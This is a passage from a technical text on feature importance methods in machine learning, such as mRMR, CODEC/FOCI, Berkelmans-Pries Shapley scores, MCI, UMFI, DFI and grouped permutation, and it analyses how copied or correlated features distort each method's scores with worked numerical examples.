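The simplest measures compare each feature with the target separately. In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, suppose the noise has variance 0.5, so Y has variance 2.5. The correlation between X1 and Y is 0.63, and its square, 0.4, is the share of Y's variance that X1 explains. Multiplying this share by 2.5 gives v({X1}) = 1. X2 and the copy C also score 1, so the three scores sum to 3, although the features together explain only 2 of Y's 2.5 units of variance.

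Adding the scores counts the information in X1 twice. Someone who reads them as shares would conclude that X1 and C account for two thirds of what the features explain, when the true share is half. Double-counting doesn't affect a ranking, because ranking doesn't add the scores. X1, C and X2 tie, and each predicts Y equally well by itself. But ranking features by their individual scores is a poor way to choose a set. An analyst who keeps the top two might keep X1 and C, which have a combined value of 1, and drop X2, which would have raised the value to 2.

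Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, not just the linear relations that correlation detects. X1 provides 0.37 bits about Y. X1 and X2 together provide 1.16 bits, more than twice as much, because knowing X1 removes variation that partly hides the effect of X2. The single-feature scores sum to 0.74 bits before the copy is added and 1.11 bits after. The second sum double-counts the copied feature but is still below the true total of 1.16 bits, so comparing the two would not reveal the double-counting.

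### Filters that subtract redundancy

A *filter* selects features before anyone trains a model. Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information*, wanted the set of features with the most information about the target, but that is hard to compute directly. Their practical substitute, mRMR (minimal redundancy, maximal relevance), adds one feature at a time. At each step it picks the feature with the highest value of

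(mutual information with Y) − (average mutual information with the features already selected).

According to MathWorks' *mRMR Feature Selection (using mutual information computation)*, correlation can replace mutual information in this formula. Suppose the filter uses correlation in the running example and selects X1 first. C then scores 0.63 − 1 = −0.37 and X2 scores 0.63 − 0 = 0.63, so the filter correctly picks X2 next.

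The penalty on C then weakens, because it is C's average correlation with the selected features. With X1 and X2 selected, that average is ½ and C scores 0.13. Suppose a fourth feature, independent of the others, explains a little of what was noise and has a correlation of 0.1 with Y. The filter would pick C before this feature, although C adds nothing. The penalty on a copy shrinks as the filter selects more independent features.

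The penalty can also exclude a feature that the prediction needs. In the earlier example of predicting a change in weight from two daily weights with a correlation of 0.99, each weight's absolute correlation with the target is only 0.07. After the filter selects one weight, the other scores 0.07 − 0.99 = −0.92. A column of random numbers scores about 0, so the filter would rank it above the second weight, which would make the prediction exact. *Feature redundancy term variation for mutual information-based feature selection* argues more generally that a feature can overlap heavily with the selected ones and still add much new information about the target. It proposes a penalty that accounts for how the candidate relates to the target once each selected feature is known.

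### The conditional dependence coefficient

Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, measure what a feature adds to the selected features as a whole. They turn Y into a series of yes-or-no questions, "is Y at least t?", and take the thresholds t from the distribution of Y itself. For a set S, let Q(S) be the variance in the answers that the features in S explain, averaged over t. Let M be the total variance in the answers, averaged in the same way. The coefficient, which they call CODEC, is then

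CODEC(j | S) = [Q(S ∪ {j}) − Q(S)] / [M − Q(S)].

The conditional dependence coefficient is the share of Y's remaining variation that feature j explains once the features in S are known. Azadkia and Chatterjee prove that it equals 0 exactly when j carries no information about Y beyond what S provides, and 1 exactly when j and S together determine Y. If S already determines Y, the coefficient is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

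In the running example, CODEC gives these scores:

| Features already known | X1 | C | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| X1 | – | 0 | 0.43 |
| all the others | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

When all the other features are known, CODEC gives exact copies a score of zero, as LOCO does. But CODEC can detect features that LOCO with squared error misses, such as one that affects only the spread of Y. In the earlier example Y = ZW + noise, neither Z nor W has any marginal importance under squared error. CODEC gives Z a positive score by itself because a large value of Z makes extreme values of Y more likely.

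To estimate the coefficient, the software ranks the cases by Y. For each case, it finds the nearest other case using the features in S, then again using S and j together. If j helps predict Y, the neighbour found with j tends to have a Y closer to the case's own. When S contains only X1 and j is its exact copy, both searches find the same neighbour, and the estimate is exactly 0. When S also contains X2, adding the copy gives X1 double weight in the distances. The software can then find a different neighbour, and the estimate is only close to 0.

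This affects FOCI, the selection method that Azadkia and Chatterjee build on the coefficient. FOCI starts with the feature that has the highest CODEC alone, then repeatedly adds the feature with the highest CODEC given those already selected, and stops when no remaining feature has an estimate above 0. In the running example, it can add C after X1 and X2 if C's estimate happens to be slightly positive. Azadkia and Chatterjee prove that, under certain conditions, FOCI's selection very probably contains all the available information about Y. They don't prove that the selection is small, so it can still include redundant copies.

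FOCI kept 14 of 57 features in a dataset of spam emails, 5 of 64 in a dataset of Polish company bankruptcies and 17 of 90 in a dataset of songs. Random forests trained on the selected features had squared errors about 13%, 10% and 1% higher than forests trained on all of them. FOCI also found the three relevant features among 1,000 in more than 90% of simulations with the target X1X2 + sin(X1X3), while the lasso and other linear methods almost never did.

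Features that help only in combination, as in the exclusive-or problem, are harder for FOCI to select. Azadkia and Chatterjee give an example with two independent features, X1 and X2, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the target is the fractional part of their sum. With 1,000 cases, the estimate for X2 was usually between −0.07 and 0.07 when X2 was considered alone, and between 0.88 and 0.94 when X1 was already known. FOCI evaluates each feature alone in its first step, so it could stop without selecting any. The estimates also converge slowly when S is large. If S and j include ten continuous features in total, halving the error takes roughly 1,000 times as many cases.

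### The Berkelmans-Pries dependency function

Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, measure how much the probabilities of Y's values change, on average, when someone learns X. For variables with separate values, the average change is

UD(X, Y) = Σₓ p(x) · Σ_y |p(y | x) − p(y)|,

where p(y) is the probability of a value y, and p(y | x) is its probability among cases with X = x. The largest change that any variable could produce is

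UD(Y, Y) = 2(1 − Σ_y p(y)²),

and the dependency of Y on X is the ratio

Dep(Y | X) = UD(X, Y) / UD(Y, Y).

The ratio is 0 exactly when X and Y are independent, and 1 when X determines Y. One-to-one recodings of X don't change the ratio, so they count as exact copies of X.

Now let X1, X2 and X3 be three independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X1 + 2·X2 + 4·X3. Y takes the values 0 to 7 equally often, so the largest possible change is 2(1 − 1/8) = 1.75. Learning one bit lowers the probabilities of four values from 1/8 to 0 and raises those of the other four from 1/8 to 1/4, for a total change of 8 × 1/8 = 1.

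| Bits known | Values still possible | Total change in probability | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 · 1/8 = 1 | 1/1.75 = 0.571 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 · 3/8 + 6 · 1/8 = 1.5 | 1.5/1.75 = 0.857 |
| 3 | 1 | 7/8 + 7 · 1/8 = 1.75 | 1 |

In this system, the dependency is the fraction of the seven wrong values that the known bits rule out. It is 4/7 with one known bit, 6/7 with two, and 1 with all three.

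### Why a copy never raises the original's score

*The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* uses this dependency as the value function, v(S) = Dep(Y | S), and takes each feature's Shapley value as its importance. In the three-bit system, a bit adds 4/7 if it enters first, 2/7 if second and 1/7 if third. Each position is equally likely, so each bit scores 1/3.

Joris Pries and his co-authors prove that adding a copy of a feature never raises the feature's own score. Their proof uses the factor that Louppe derived for totally randomized trees. Adding a copy to a table of p features multiplies the weight of each set of k other features by (p − k)/(p + 1), which is always less than 1, and sets that contain the copy contribute nothing. Knowing more features never lowers the dependency, so no term is negative, and the score falls unless it was already 0.

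The same proof works for Shapley values computed from any value function that never decreases when features are added, including mutual information and explained variance. It covers the score of each copy but doesn't determine the group's total.

For the three bits, p = 3 and the factors are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. After we add C, a copy of X1, the score of X1 is

⅓ · (¾ · 4/7 + ½ · 2/7 + ¼ · 1/7) = 17/84 = 0.202.

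C has the same score. This explains the earlier results for this system, where the group total rises from 0.333 to 34/84 = 0.405 (0.404 from the rounded scores) and X2 and X3 fall to 0.298 each.

### The same copy under other measures

Mutual information gives a different result for the same table. Each of the three original features halves the number of possible values of Y, so it adds exactly 1 bit of information whether it enters first, second or third. Before X1 is copied, each feature scores 1/3 because it accounts for 1 of the 3 bits in Y. Afterwards, X1 and its copy C split that 1/3 equally, scoring 1/6 each, and X2 and X3 keep their scores.

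Under a third measure, the result is reversed, and copying X1 lowers the group total. Let v be the chance of guessing Y correctly, rescaled so that a blind guess counts as 0 and certainty as 1. Before rescaling, the chance rises from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and 1 as the bits become known, so the last bit adds the most.

| Measure of value | Added by the first, second and third bit | X1 and C, each | X1 and C together | X2 and X3, each |
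|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkelmans-Pries dependency | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | 0.202 | 0.405 | 0.298 |
| Mutual information (share) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Chance of a correct guess | 0.143, 0.286, 0.571 | 0.131 | 0.262 | 0.369 |

Every row uses the same data, copy and Shapley formula. The rows differ only in whether the analyst counts wrong values ruled out, halvings or correct guesses, and here that choice determines whether copying raises the group total, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Copying does not always leave the total unchanged under mutual information, since it lowered the total in the exclusive-or problem.

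Berkelmans and colleagues considered mutual information divided by the entropy of Y, which also runs from 0 to 1. They rejected it because it doesn't work for some continuous targets and because it fails a requirement they set. Suppose someone picks one of several independent variables at random and reveals its value without saying which variable it was. If a variable had probability p of being picked, they require its dependency on the revealed value to be p. With two fair coins and an even chance of picking either, the revealed side matches the first coin in three quarters of cases. The Berkelmans-Pries dependency is then 0.5, as required, while the mutual information is 0.19 of a possible 1 bit. For discrete data, this requirement is their only ground for rejecting the rescaled mutual information, so an analyst who doesn't find it compelling has little reason to accept the inflation that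 comes with their function.

All three measures in the table treat the values of Y as labels. Explained variance treats them as quantities, and gives X1, X2 and X3 about 5%, 19% and 76% of the credit, because a mistake about X3 shifts the prediction by 4 and a mistake about X1 only by 1. The bits' contributions to the variance add up, so copying a bit leaves its group total unchanged. CODEC also uses the order of the values, and gives the bits 0.05, 0.14 and 0.52 when each is used alone. Treating values as labels suits a target such as blood type, but a target such as price is better treated as a quantity.

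Inflation under the Berkelmans-Pries score is larger when single features come close to determining the target. One of the test datasets in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* has a target with 1,000 equally common values. The features are the target itself and two coarser versions, rounded down to 50 and to 10 levels. The full version scores 0.361. When a copy of it is added, the two score 0.262 each, or 0.524 together. Even the version with 10 levels rules out about 90% of the wrong values, so whichever feature enters first gets nearly all the credit. A copy makes it more likely that a full version enters first.

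### A test of 468 methods

Pries and his co-authors collected 196 importance methods from R and Python packages. Combining these with different prediction models gave 468 methods, including their own. They ran each method on 28 small artificial datasets, among them the three-bit system, the exclusive-or problem and the rounded target, with and without copies. Each dataset had 1,000 or 2,000 cases, and they fixed how often each combination of values occurred instead of drawing it at random. They checked 18 properties, allowed an error of 0.01, and limited each method to an hour per dataset.

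Two of the tests concern copies. One checked whether adding a feature with no new information changed the sum of all scores. The sum changed for 369 methods and stayed the same for 92, and the test gave no result for the other 7. Among the 369, the sum rose at least once for 279 and fell at least once for 232, so at least 142 had both. The other test checked whether adding a copy of a feature raised the original's score. The score rose for 58 methods and did not rise for 365, and the test gave no result for 45.

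The figure of 369 covers more than copying. The added features also included constants, random columns and columns that determine the target by themselves. Pries's dissertation, *Fundamentals of Data Science*, breaks the failures down by dataset:

| Change to the table | Methods whose total changed |
|---|---|
| Three bits, with a copy of one bit | 188 |
| Three bits, with a copy and a column that determines Y | 302 |
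| Exclusive-or, with a copy of one feature | 124 |
| Rounded target, with a copy of the full version | 95 |

A copy alone therefore changed the total for between 20% and 40% of the methods, compared with 79% in the headline figure.

Some of these changes may come from chance. The researchers ran each method only once and used a tolerance of 0.01 for all of them, although the methods' scales differ widely. They mention a random forest method whose five scores added up to 94.6 in one run and 93.5 in another on the same data, a difference over 100 times the tolerance. Random variation may also explain the increase in some of the 58 methods where a copy seemed to raise the original's score.

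The tests also favour the researchers' own method, because they derived the tests from properties they had proved for it. Their method passed all 18, while the next best methods passed 11. Requiring the scores to add up to a fixed total is reasonable for a method that divides credit, but wrong for a correlation, which should give a copy full credit, or for marginal contribution importance, which by design keeps the original's score unchanged when a copy is added. A single-feature score easily passes the test on the original's score, because it ignores the other columns. Pries and his co-authors acknowledge that what counts as a correct score is subjective, that the tests are not equally hard, and that passing one doesn't prove a method has the property it tests.

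### Binning, small samples and cost

The estimated Berkelmans-Pries dependency of a continuous variable varies with how the analyst groups its values into bins. Berkelmans and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases of a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target equal to the feature plus a little noise. The true dependency was 0.621. Their estimate was too high with few bins, fell close to the true value as they added more, and then rose again. They don't know of a rule for choosing the right number of bins.

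Finer bins can only raise a feature's score, since the dependency never falls when a feature keeps more detail. If the bins are so fine that every row has its own value in every column, each column appears to determine the target. Five such columns would score 0.2 each. If we copied one, all six would score 1/6, and the copied pair would hold a third of the credit instead of a fifth. Overly fine binning therefore gives useless columns credit and makes inflation worse.

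Small samples cause the same problem even with few values per column. Pries and his co-authors describe an example with five features and a target, all independent random digits. The features have 100,000 possible combinations, so in a sample of 1,000 cases nearly every case has a unique combination, and the five features together seem to determine the target. Each feature gets a score of about 0.2, although it should get 0.

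The dependency function can also make an informative feature look redundant. In another example from the same paper, Y is a fair coin flip, and knowing X2 raises the probability of one outcome to 3 in 4. In half the cases, X1 then changes that probability to 7 in 8 or 5 in 8. The average shift in probability is the same with or without X1, so X1 adds nothing to X2 by this measure, although it shows which predictions deserve more confidence. If importance were measured by mutual information, X1 would add something.

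As with other Shapley values, an exact calculation covers every set of features, so each extra column doubles the work, even if it is a copy. The analyst can also look up the best set of any size from the same results. With the copied bit in the table, the best set of three is X2, X3 and either X1 or C.

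## Scores designed to stay the same when a feature is copied

Copying a feature lowers its Shapley value, because the Shapley value averages over sets that may already contain the copy. Catav and colleagues take the maximum instead of the average. Their *marginal contribution importance* (MCI) is the most that a feature adds to any set S of the other features:

MCI(j) = max over S of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

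In the running example, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and C is an exact copy of X1. X1 adds 1 to the empty set and nothing to any set that contains C, so its score is 1. C scores 1 for the same reason, and X2 scores 1 because it adds 1 to every set. If the noisy copy N with ρ = 0.9 replaces C, X1 scores 1, N scores 0.81 and X2 scores 1.

These scores equal the features' marginal importances. Catav and colleagues prove that MCI and marginal importance agree when features have diminishing returns, since each feature then adds most to the empty set. They differ when a feature adds more to some set of other features than to the empty set. In the earlier example Y = ZW + noise, where Q is a proxy for Z with ρ = 0.9, all three features have a marginal importance of 0, but their MCI scores are 1 for Z, 1 for W and 0.81 for Q.

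### Three axioms

Catav and colleagues derive MCI from three requirements:

- *Marginal contribution*: a feature scores at least its conditional importance, the value lost when it leaves the full table.
- *Elimination*: deleting other features never raises a feature's score.
- *Minimalism*: every feature gets the lowest score that the other two requirements allow.

The elimination rule is based on the fact that some features are useful only in combination with others. Adding features to a table can therefore raise another feature's score, but it should not lower the score that feature had in the smaller table. Shapley values break this rule, because deleting C raises the score of X1 from ½ to 1.

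Only MCI meets all three requirements:

1. Let S be the set to which feature j adds the most. Delete every feature except j and those in S.
2. In this smaller table, the conditional importance of j is v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), which is MCI(j). By the marginal contribution axiom, j scores at least this much.
3. By elimination, putting the deleted features back can't lower the score. So j scores at least MCI(j) in the full table too.
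4. MCI itself satisfies the first two axioms, so it is the lowest score that does.

A similar argument shows that adding C changes no existing score. Scores cannot fall, because the maximum is taken over all the old sets plus those that contain C. They also cannot rise. X1 adds nothing to a set that contains C, and any other feature adds the same amount if C is replaced with X1, or dropped when X1 is already there. The resulting set was already included in the maximum before C was added.

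In the three-feature example, adding three copies of f1 moved it from first place to last under Shapley values. Under MCI, f1 scores 0.75 bits and f2 and f3 score 0.25 bits each, no matter how many copies of f1 the table holds.

### What the maximum costs

The MCI scores of X1, C and X2 sum to 3, although the features together explain only 2. Some excess is unavoidable for any score that treats copies equally and doesn't change when a feature is copied. So, as with single-feature scores, an analyst can't read MCI scores as shares or choose a set of features by keeping the top few.

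Adding a redundant column that isn't a copy can still change MCI scores. Suppose A and B are independent with variance 1, and the target is A. B scores 0. Now add their sum, T = A + B, which contains no new information. T alone explains half of the target's variance, and T and B together explain all of it, because T − B = A. The MCI of B therefore rises to 0.5, even though B is unrelated to the target.

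Another problem is that estimation error tends to raise the scores. Each score is the largest of many estimated gains, and the largest estimate is likely to have a positive error. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, a useless feature tested on 1,000 sets would score about 0.03 on average. Errors for overlapping sets are related, so the real effect is smaller. Catav and colleagues prove that with enough cases all the estimated scores are probably close to the true ones, but scores from smaller samples still tend to be too high. Their software checks only some of the sets to save time, which pushes scores down.

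A test in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* fits this explanation. It used breast cancer data with 10 genes known to be linked to the disease and 40 others, whose values the researchers shuffled among patients to break any link. Across 200 runs with 500 patients each, MCI gave all 40 shuffled genes a median score above zero.

### Duplicating a breast cancer gene

Catav and colleagues had used the same 50 genes, without shuffling, to test the effect of copies. The data cover 571 patients with one of four subtypes of breast cancer. The researchers measured the value of a set of genes by how well a logistic regression predicted the subtype from it, and estimated MCI and Shapley values from about 33,000 random orderings. For each method, they then added three copies of its top-ranked gene and compared the rankings before and after, counting only the highest-placed copy. A distance of 0 means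 that the ranking did not change:

| Score | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Each gene alone (marginal) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removing one gene (conditional) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Under Shapley values, the gene that had been third replaced the duplicated gene, BCL11A, in first place. MCI kept the top of the ranking intact, but so did marginal importance, which scores each gene alone and needs only 50 models. Both methods also placed genes with known links to breast cancer in the top three, and Catav and colleagues infer that the genes have no strong joint effects in these data. The experiment therefore confirms that MCI resists copying, but it is a poor test of MCI's main advantage over marginal importance.

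Duplication disrupted Shapley rankings less in six other datasets, where the top feature lost first place only on heart disease and wine quality. MCI scores hardly changed in any of the six, but small changes can reorder features with similar scores. Across all 11 wine features, the MCI ranking changed more than the Shapley ranking (0.18 against 0.05).

### Removing the overlap before scoring

*Ultra-marginal feature importance* (UMFI) avoids the search over sets. To score feature j, the analyst first transforms the other features so that they no longer depend on j but keep the rest of their information. If R is the transformed set, then

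UMFI(j) = v(R ∪ {j}) − v(R).

One way to do this is to take every feature other than j and subtract its best linear prediction from j. In the running example, scoring X1 means subtracting X1 from C, which leaves a column of zeros, while X2 stays the same. X2 alone is worth 1 and X2 with X1 is worth 2, so X1 scores 1. C and X2 also score 1, and the noisy copy N scores 0.81, as under MCI. The total column T no longer causes a problem, because subtracting B from T leaves A, and B then adds nothing.

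UMFI fits two models per feature, whereas exact MCI fits one for every set of features. In one hour on the same computer, exact MCI could process 19 features, MCI limited to small sets could process 130, and UMFI with linear regression could process about 4,000.

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* compares MCI and UMFI on data where the target is x1 + x2, x3 is a near-copy of x1, and x4 is irrelevant. The paper reports 100 simulations of 1,000 cases each, with random forests estimating the values. UMFI with linear regression scored x1 and x2 about equally and gave x4 almost no importance. MCI scored x2 slightly higher than x1 and gave x4 some importance. The true MCI of x4 is 0, so its score must come from estimation error.

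Another simulation shows a weakness of MCI that more data wouldn't fix. The features x1 and x2 each have variance 2 and have a correlation of 0.5, as do x3 and x4. The target is the sum of all four plus an interaction, the sign of x1 times x2. Alone, x1 explains about 4.5 units of variance, because it also predicts part of x2. Once x2 is known, x1 adds at most 2.5 units, even counting the interaction. MCI uses the larger figure, which includes almost none of the interaction, so it scored all four features about equally. UMFI correctly ranked x1 and x2 above x3 and x4.

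The theory behind UMFI requires a perfect transformation, in which the new columns are independent of j and, together with j, keep all the information about the target. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* argues that under these conditions, adding any redundant column leaves the existing scores unchanged. But more than one transformation can meet the conditions, and the scores can depend on which one is used. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent coin flips and the target is X2. To score X1, we could leave X2 alone, since it is already independent of X1, and X1 would score 0. We could also replace X2 with a column that is true when the two flips differ. That column is independent of X1 too, and together they determine X2, but now X1 gets full credit.

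UMFI scores also vary more between samples than MCI scores. In the test with shuffled genes, the typical spread across runs was 42% of the median score for UMFI with linear regression and 7% for MCI. However, UMFI with linear regression gave 39 of the 40 shuffled genes a median score of zero. UMFI can instead use *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. That version gave 31 of the 40 a median score of zero. On river data with more heavily overlapping features, neither method completely removed the dependence between features.

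### Mapping the features to independent coordinates

Du and colleagues transform all the features at once. Their *Disentangled Feature Importance* (DFI) has three steps:

1. Map the features to new coordinates, Z1, Z2 and so on, that are independent of one another.
2. Give each coordinate its LOCO score. Independent coordinates cause no correlation distortion.
3. Carry the scores back. Each feature receives a part of every coordinate's score, equal to the score times the square of the rate at which the feature changes with that coordinate.

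For jointly normal features, optimal transport gives a symmetric mapping. With a noisy copy in the running example, it is

X1 = pZ1 + qZ2  N = qZ1 + pZ2,

where p² + q² = 1 and 2pq = ρ. At ρ = 0.9, p² is 0.718 and q² is 0.282, and these are also the scores of Z1 and Z2. Carrying them back gives X1 a score of 0.718² + 0.282² = 0.595 and N a score of 2 · 0.718 · 0.282 = 0.405. These equal the Shapley values, and the two methods agree for any pair of correlated normal features in a linear model. With an exact copy, X1 and C therefore score ½ each.

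Yet when Du and colleagues discuss exact copies, both copies get the full score. They use a different mapping there, in which Z1 is the shared feature and Z2 is unrelated noise. Their framework also allows mappings that build the coordinates one feature at a time, setting Z1 equal to one feature and using Z2 for whatever is left of the next:

| Mapping | X1 and N (ρ = 0.9) | X1 and C |
|---|---|---|
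| Symmetric | 0.595, 0.405 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| X1 first | 1, 0.81 | 1, 1 |
| Third column first | 0.69, 0.81 | 1, 1 |

All of these mappings produce independent coordinates. Du and colleagues acknowledge that changing the mapping changes what DFI measures, and compare this to choosing a loss function. But the choice of mapping also determines whether copying a feature halves its score or leaves it unchanged.

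In one of the paper's simulations, the target was 5·X1 plus noise, and a second feature had a correlation of 0.8 with X1. The explained variance was 25. DFI and Shapley values both gave X1 at least 16 and the second feature a smaller amount, as the formulas predict (17 and 8). LOCO gave X1 much less, because X1's true LOCO score is 9. DFI ran much faster than the Shapley calculation.

The scores are harder to interpret when features have a curved relationship, because a single feature can score more than the variance explained by the whole table. Suppose the table contains U, which is standard normal, and U², rescaled to variance 1. If Z1 is U, then the score of U equals the whole explained variance, and the score of U² is twice as large because the squared rate at which it changes with U averages 2.

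### Reweighting cases and subtracting predictions

Fröhlich and colleagues change how a forest chooses its splits. When a tree considers feature j, their *local sample weighting* gives each case the weight

P(value of j) / P(value of j, given the other features).

Unusual combinations of feature values get large weights, so that feature j is independent of the other features in the weighted data. In the paper's example, two features are each 0 or 1 and agree in 80% of cases, and the target equals the first feature. The target averages 0.2 where the second feature is 0 and 0.8 where it is 1, so a split on the second feature looks useful. The method weights cases where the features agree by 0.625 and cases where they differ by 2.5. The target then averages 0.5 on both sides of the split, so the split gains nothing.

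Relying on rare cases reduces the effective sample size, in this example to about 64% of the original. If the features agreed in 99% of cases, it would be 4%. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore cap the weights to keep the effective sample size above a chosen minimum, which was 25% of the original in their forest simulations. With that minimum, the correction is only partial for two such features that agree in more than about 93% of cases. With an exact copy, there are no disagreeing cases to emphasise, so all cases get the same weight, and a forest that breaks ties at random divides the credit between X1 and C as usual.

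The method helps most when a useless feature correlates with several useful ones. In one simulation with 100 features and 5,000 cases, the target depended only on X1, X2 and noise, and a useless feature, X3, had a correlation of 0.8 with both X1 and X2. Fröhlich and colleagues scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means that X1 and X2 come first. The ordinary forest scored 0.417, the score for ranking X3 first, followed by X1 and X2. Weighting raised this to 0.656 for continuous features and 0.999 for features with three possible values, with almost no effect on prediction. With only 500 cases, weighting did not improve the score for the three-valued features.

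In *A Notion of Feature Importance by Decorrelation and Detection of Trends*, Gerstorfer, Krieg and Hahn-Klimroth (2023) use *Gram-Schmidt decorrelation*, which takes the features in order and subtracts from each one whatever the earlier ones predict linearly. To score a feature, they put it last, train a forest on the resulting columns, and record the last column's impurity importance. They average this importance over several orders of the other features, multiply it by a measure of how well the feature predicts the target on its own, and rescale the scores to sum to 1.

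If a feature has an exact copy, nothing is left of it after the subtraction, so X1 and C would both score 0 and X2 would get all the credit. LOCO treats copies the same way. A noisy copy of a relevant feature should also score close to 0, because only its noise is left.

Gerstorfer and colleagues found otherwise when they simulated 100 cases in which the target depended on X0, X1 and X2, and added a noisy version of X0 that had a correlation of about 0.95 with it. The noisy version scored about as high as X0 and higher than X1 and X2. One possible reason is that their printed formula subtracts a multiple of the feature itself instead of multiples of the earlier features. As printed, it would only rescale the column, which makes no difference to a forest. But the formula may be a misprint, and a version that predicted each feature with a random forest gave similar scores. With only 100 cases,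 forests may also remove the overlap poorly and assign importance to noise.

### Penalising similar features in payments

A market for data needs a different kind of protection, because sellers can copy their data at no cost and Shapley payments reward them for it. *A Marketplace for Data* reduces each feature's Shapley value φ(j) according to how similar it is to the other features on sale:

payment(j) = φ(j) · exp(−λ · Σᵢ sim(i, j)),

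where sim(i, j) runs from 0 for unrelated features to 1 for identical ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is the natural logarithm of 2. Each identical listing then halves the payment. A seller who adds k copies has k + 1 listings, each with a Shapley value no higher than the original's and each halved k more times. Their total payment is at most (k + 1)/2ᵏ of the original payment, so copying never pays.

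Copying a feature can still hurt a competitor. If sellers A and B offer identical features worth 1 together, the penalty reduces each seller's payment from ½ to ¼. If A then lists her feature a second time, each of the three listings earns 1/12. A's income falls by a third, to 1/6, and B's falls by two thirds, to 1/12.

Honest sellers also receive less whenever their data are correlated. *A Marketplace for Data* gives the example of shops that sell counts of passing customers to a logistics company for forecasting demand. Shops on the same street would have similar counts even if nobody copied. If similarity is measured by absolute correlation, the sellers of X1 and N at ρ = 0.9 receive 0.32 and 0.22 instead of 0.595 and 0.405. The penalty also adds up across many weak correlations. In a market with 30 sellers and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, each seller would keep only 0.24%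 of her Shapley value.

The penalty does not depend on what the buyer wants to predict. In the earlier example of two daily weights with a correlation of 0.99, it cuts each weight's share of the explained variance from 50% to about 25%, although the prediction requires both.

A seller can also avoid a penalty based on correlation. Suppose A and B both sell U, which is symmetric around zero, and the buyer wants to predict U². Each earns ¼ after the penalty. If A also lists U², which is uncorrelated with U, each of the three listings has a Shapley value of ⅓. U² is not penalised and earns the full ⅓, while A's original listing earns ⅙, so her income doubles to ½. A similarity measure that detects every kind of dependence would prevent this, but it would also penalise a larger number of honest sellers.

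## Grouping copies and checking the result

The methods so far give every copy its own score. An analyst can instead find the copies first and score each group of them as one feature. This works with most of the usual scores, but the result depends on how the analyst chooses the groups.

### Finding the copies

The usual first step is to compute a rank correlation for every pair of features. *Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each value with its rank, so it equals 1 if one feature always rises with the other and −1 if it always falls as the other rises. A price and its logarithm therefore count as copies. The measure doesn't detect relationships that change direction, such as the one between U and U², or redundancy that involves several columns, such as a questionnaire total whose correlation with each of its ten items is only 0.32.

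Predicting each feature from all the others can detect both. Parr and colleagues did this for the breast cancer data, using random forests to find how predictable each feature was (its R²) and which other features were important for predicting it. Mean radius, for example, was very important for predicting mean perimeter and mean area, so they dropped those two. They dropped seven more features for similar reasons, and a forest trained on the remaining 21 was about as accurate as one trained on all 30.

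A high R² doesn't show which feature to delete. If a table contains X1, X2 and their total T, each has an R² of 1, so deleting every predictable feature would remove all three. It is safer to delete one feature, then recompute R² for the rest. R² also doesn't measure whether a feature helps predict the target. Two daily weights with a correlation of 0.99 predict each other with an R² of 0.98, but predicting the change in weight requires both. The analyst should therefore compare the model's accuracy before and after any deletion.

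### Clustering and its thresholds

The breast cancer example from scikit-learn, in which no single feature had seemed to matter, sorts the features into groups by *hierarchical clustering*:

1. Compute the Spearman correlation of every pair and turn it into a distance, 1 − |correlation|.
2. Start with each feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merge two clusters. The example uses Ward's method, which picks the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters.
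3. Draw the mergers as a tree, choose a threshold distance by eye, and undo all mergers above it. The example uses a threshold of 1.
4. Keep the first feature of each cluster and train a new forest.

The forest's test accuracy was 0.97 both with all 30 features and with the selected ones. With 143 test cases and only about four errors, this comparison rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a small one.

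Under Ward's method, a threshold of 1 does not reliably separate uncorrelated features. Two single features are never more than 1 apart, so at most one feature can stay by itself. In a table with only the independent features X1 and X2, the procedure would merge them and discard one. The threshold happens to work after we add the exact copy C, because X1 and C merge at a distance of 0 and X2 would join them only at 1.15.

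The procedure fails when the total T replaces C. T merges with one of its two items at 0.31, and the other item joins at 0.84, so all three columns form one cluster. Keeping only X1 lowers the table's value from 2 to 1. A threshold of 0.5 would have left two clusters and lost nothing, but the correlations alone don't show that 0.5 is the better choice.

Chains of correlated features have no natural boundaries between clusters. Suppose a table has eleven hourly temperature readings, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with the next. The correlation falls to 0.81 for readings two hours apart and to 0.35 between the first and last. If distance is one minus the correlation and one close pair is enough to join two clusters, a threshold of 0.15 groups all eleven readings together, although the first explains only 12% of the variance of the last. If every pair in a cluster must be close, the same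 threshold allows only pairs of neighbours. Whether the 3 o'clock reading is grouped with 2 o'clock or 4 o'clock then depends on small differences between samples.

### Keeping one copy

With exact copies, dropping all but one restores the original table, so every score returns to its original value. With a noisy copy, it matters which feature is kept, since keeping N instead of X1 at ρ = 0.9 lowers the value of the table from 2 to 1.81.

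The feature that remains represents its whole group, and a reader can easily mistake it for the cause. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) shows how this happens even when many models agree. In its simulation, the target depends on features 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1000. The features used most often by near-optimal models with few inputs included feature 599 instead of feature 600. The two had similar importance, so they were almost interchangeable as predictors. An analyst should therefore list every feature in each group alongside the one that was kept.

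### Shuffling a group together

Joint shuffling keeps all the columns and scores the group. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, apply one random reordering of the cases to every column in the group, so the columns still match one another but no longer match the target or the other features. If the model adds the group's contribution to that of the other features and predicts as well as possible, the score is

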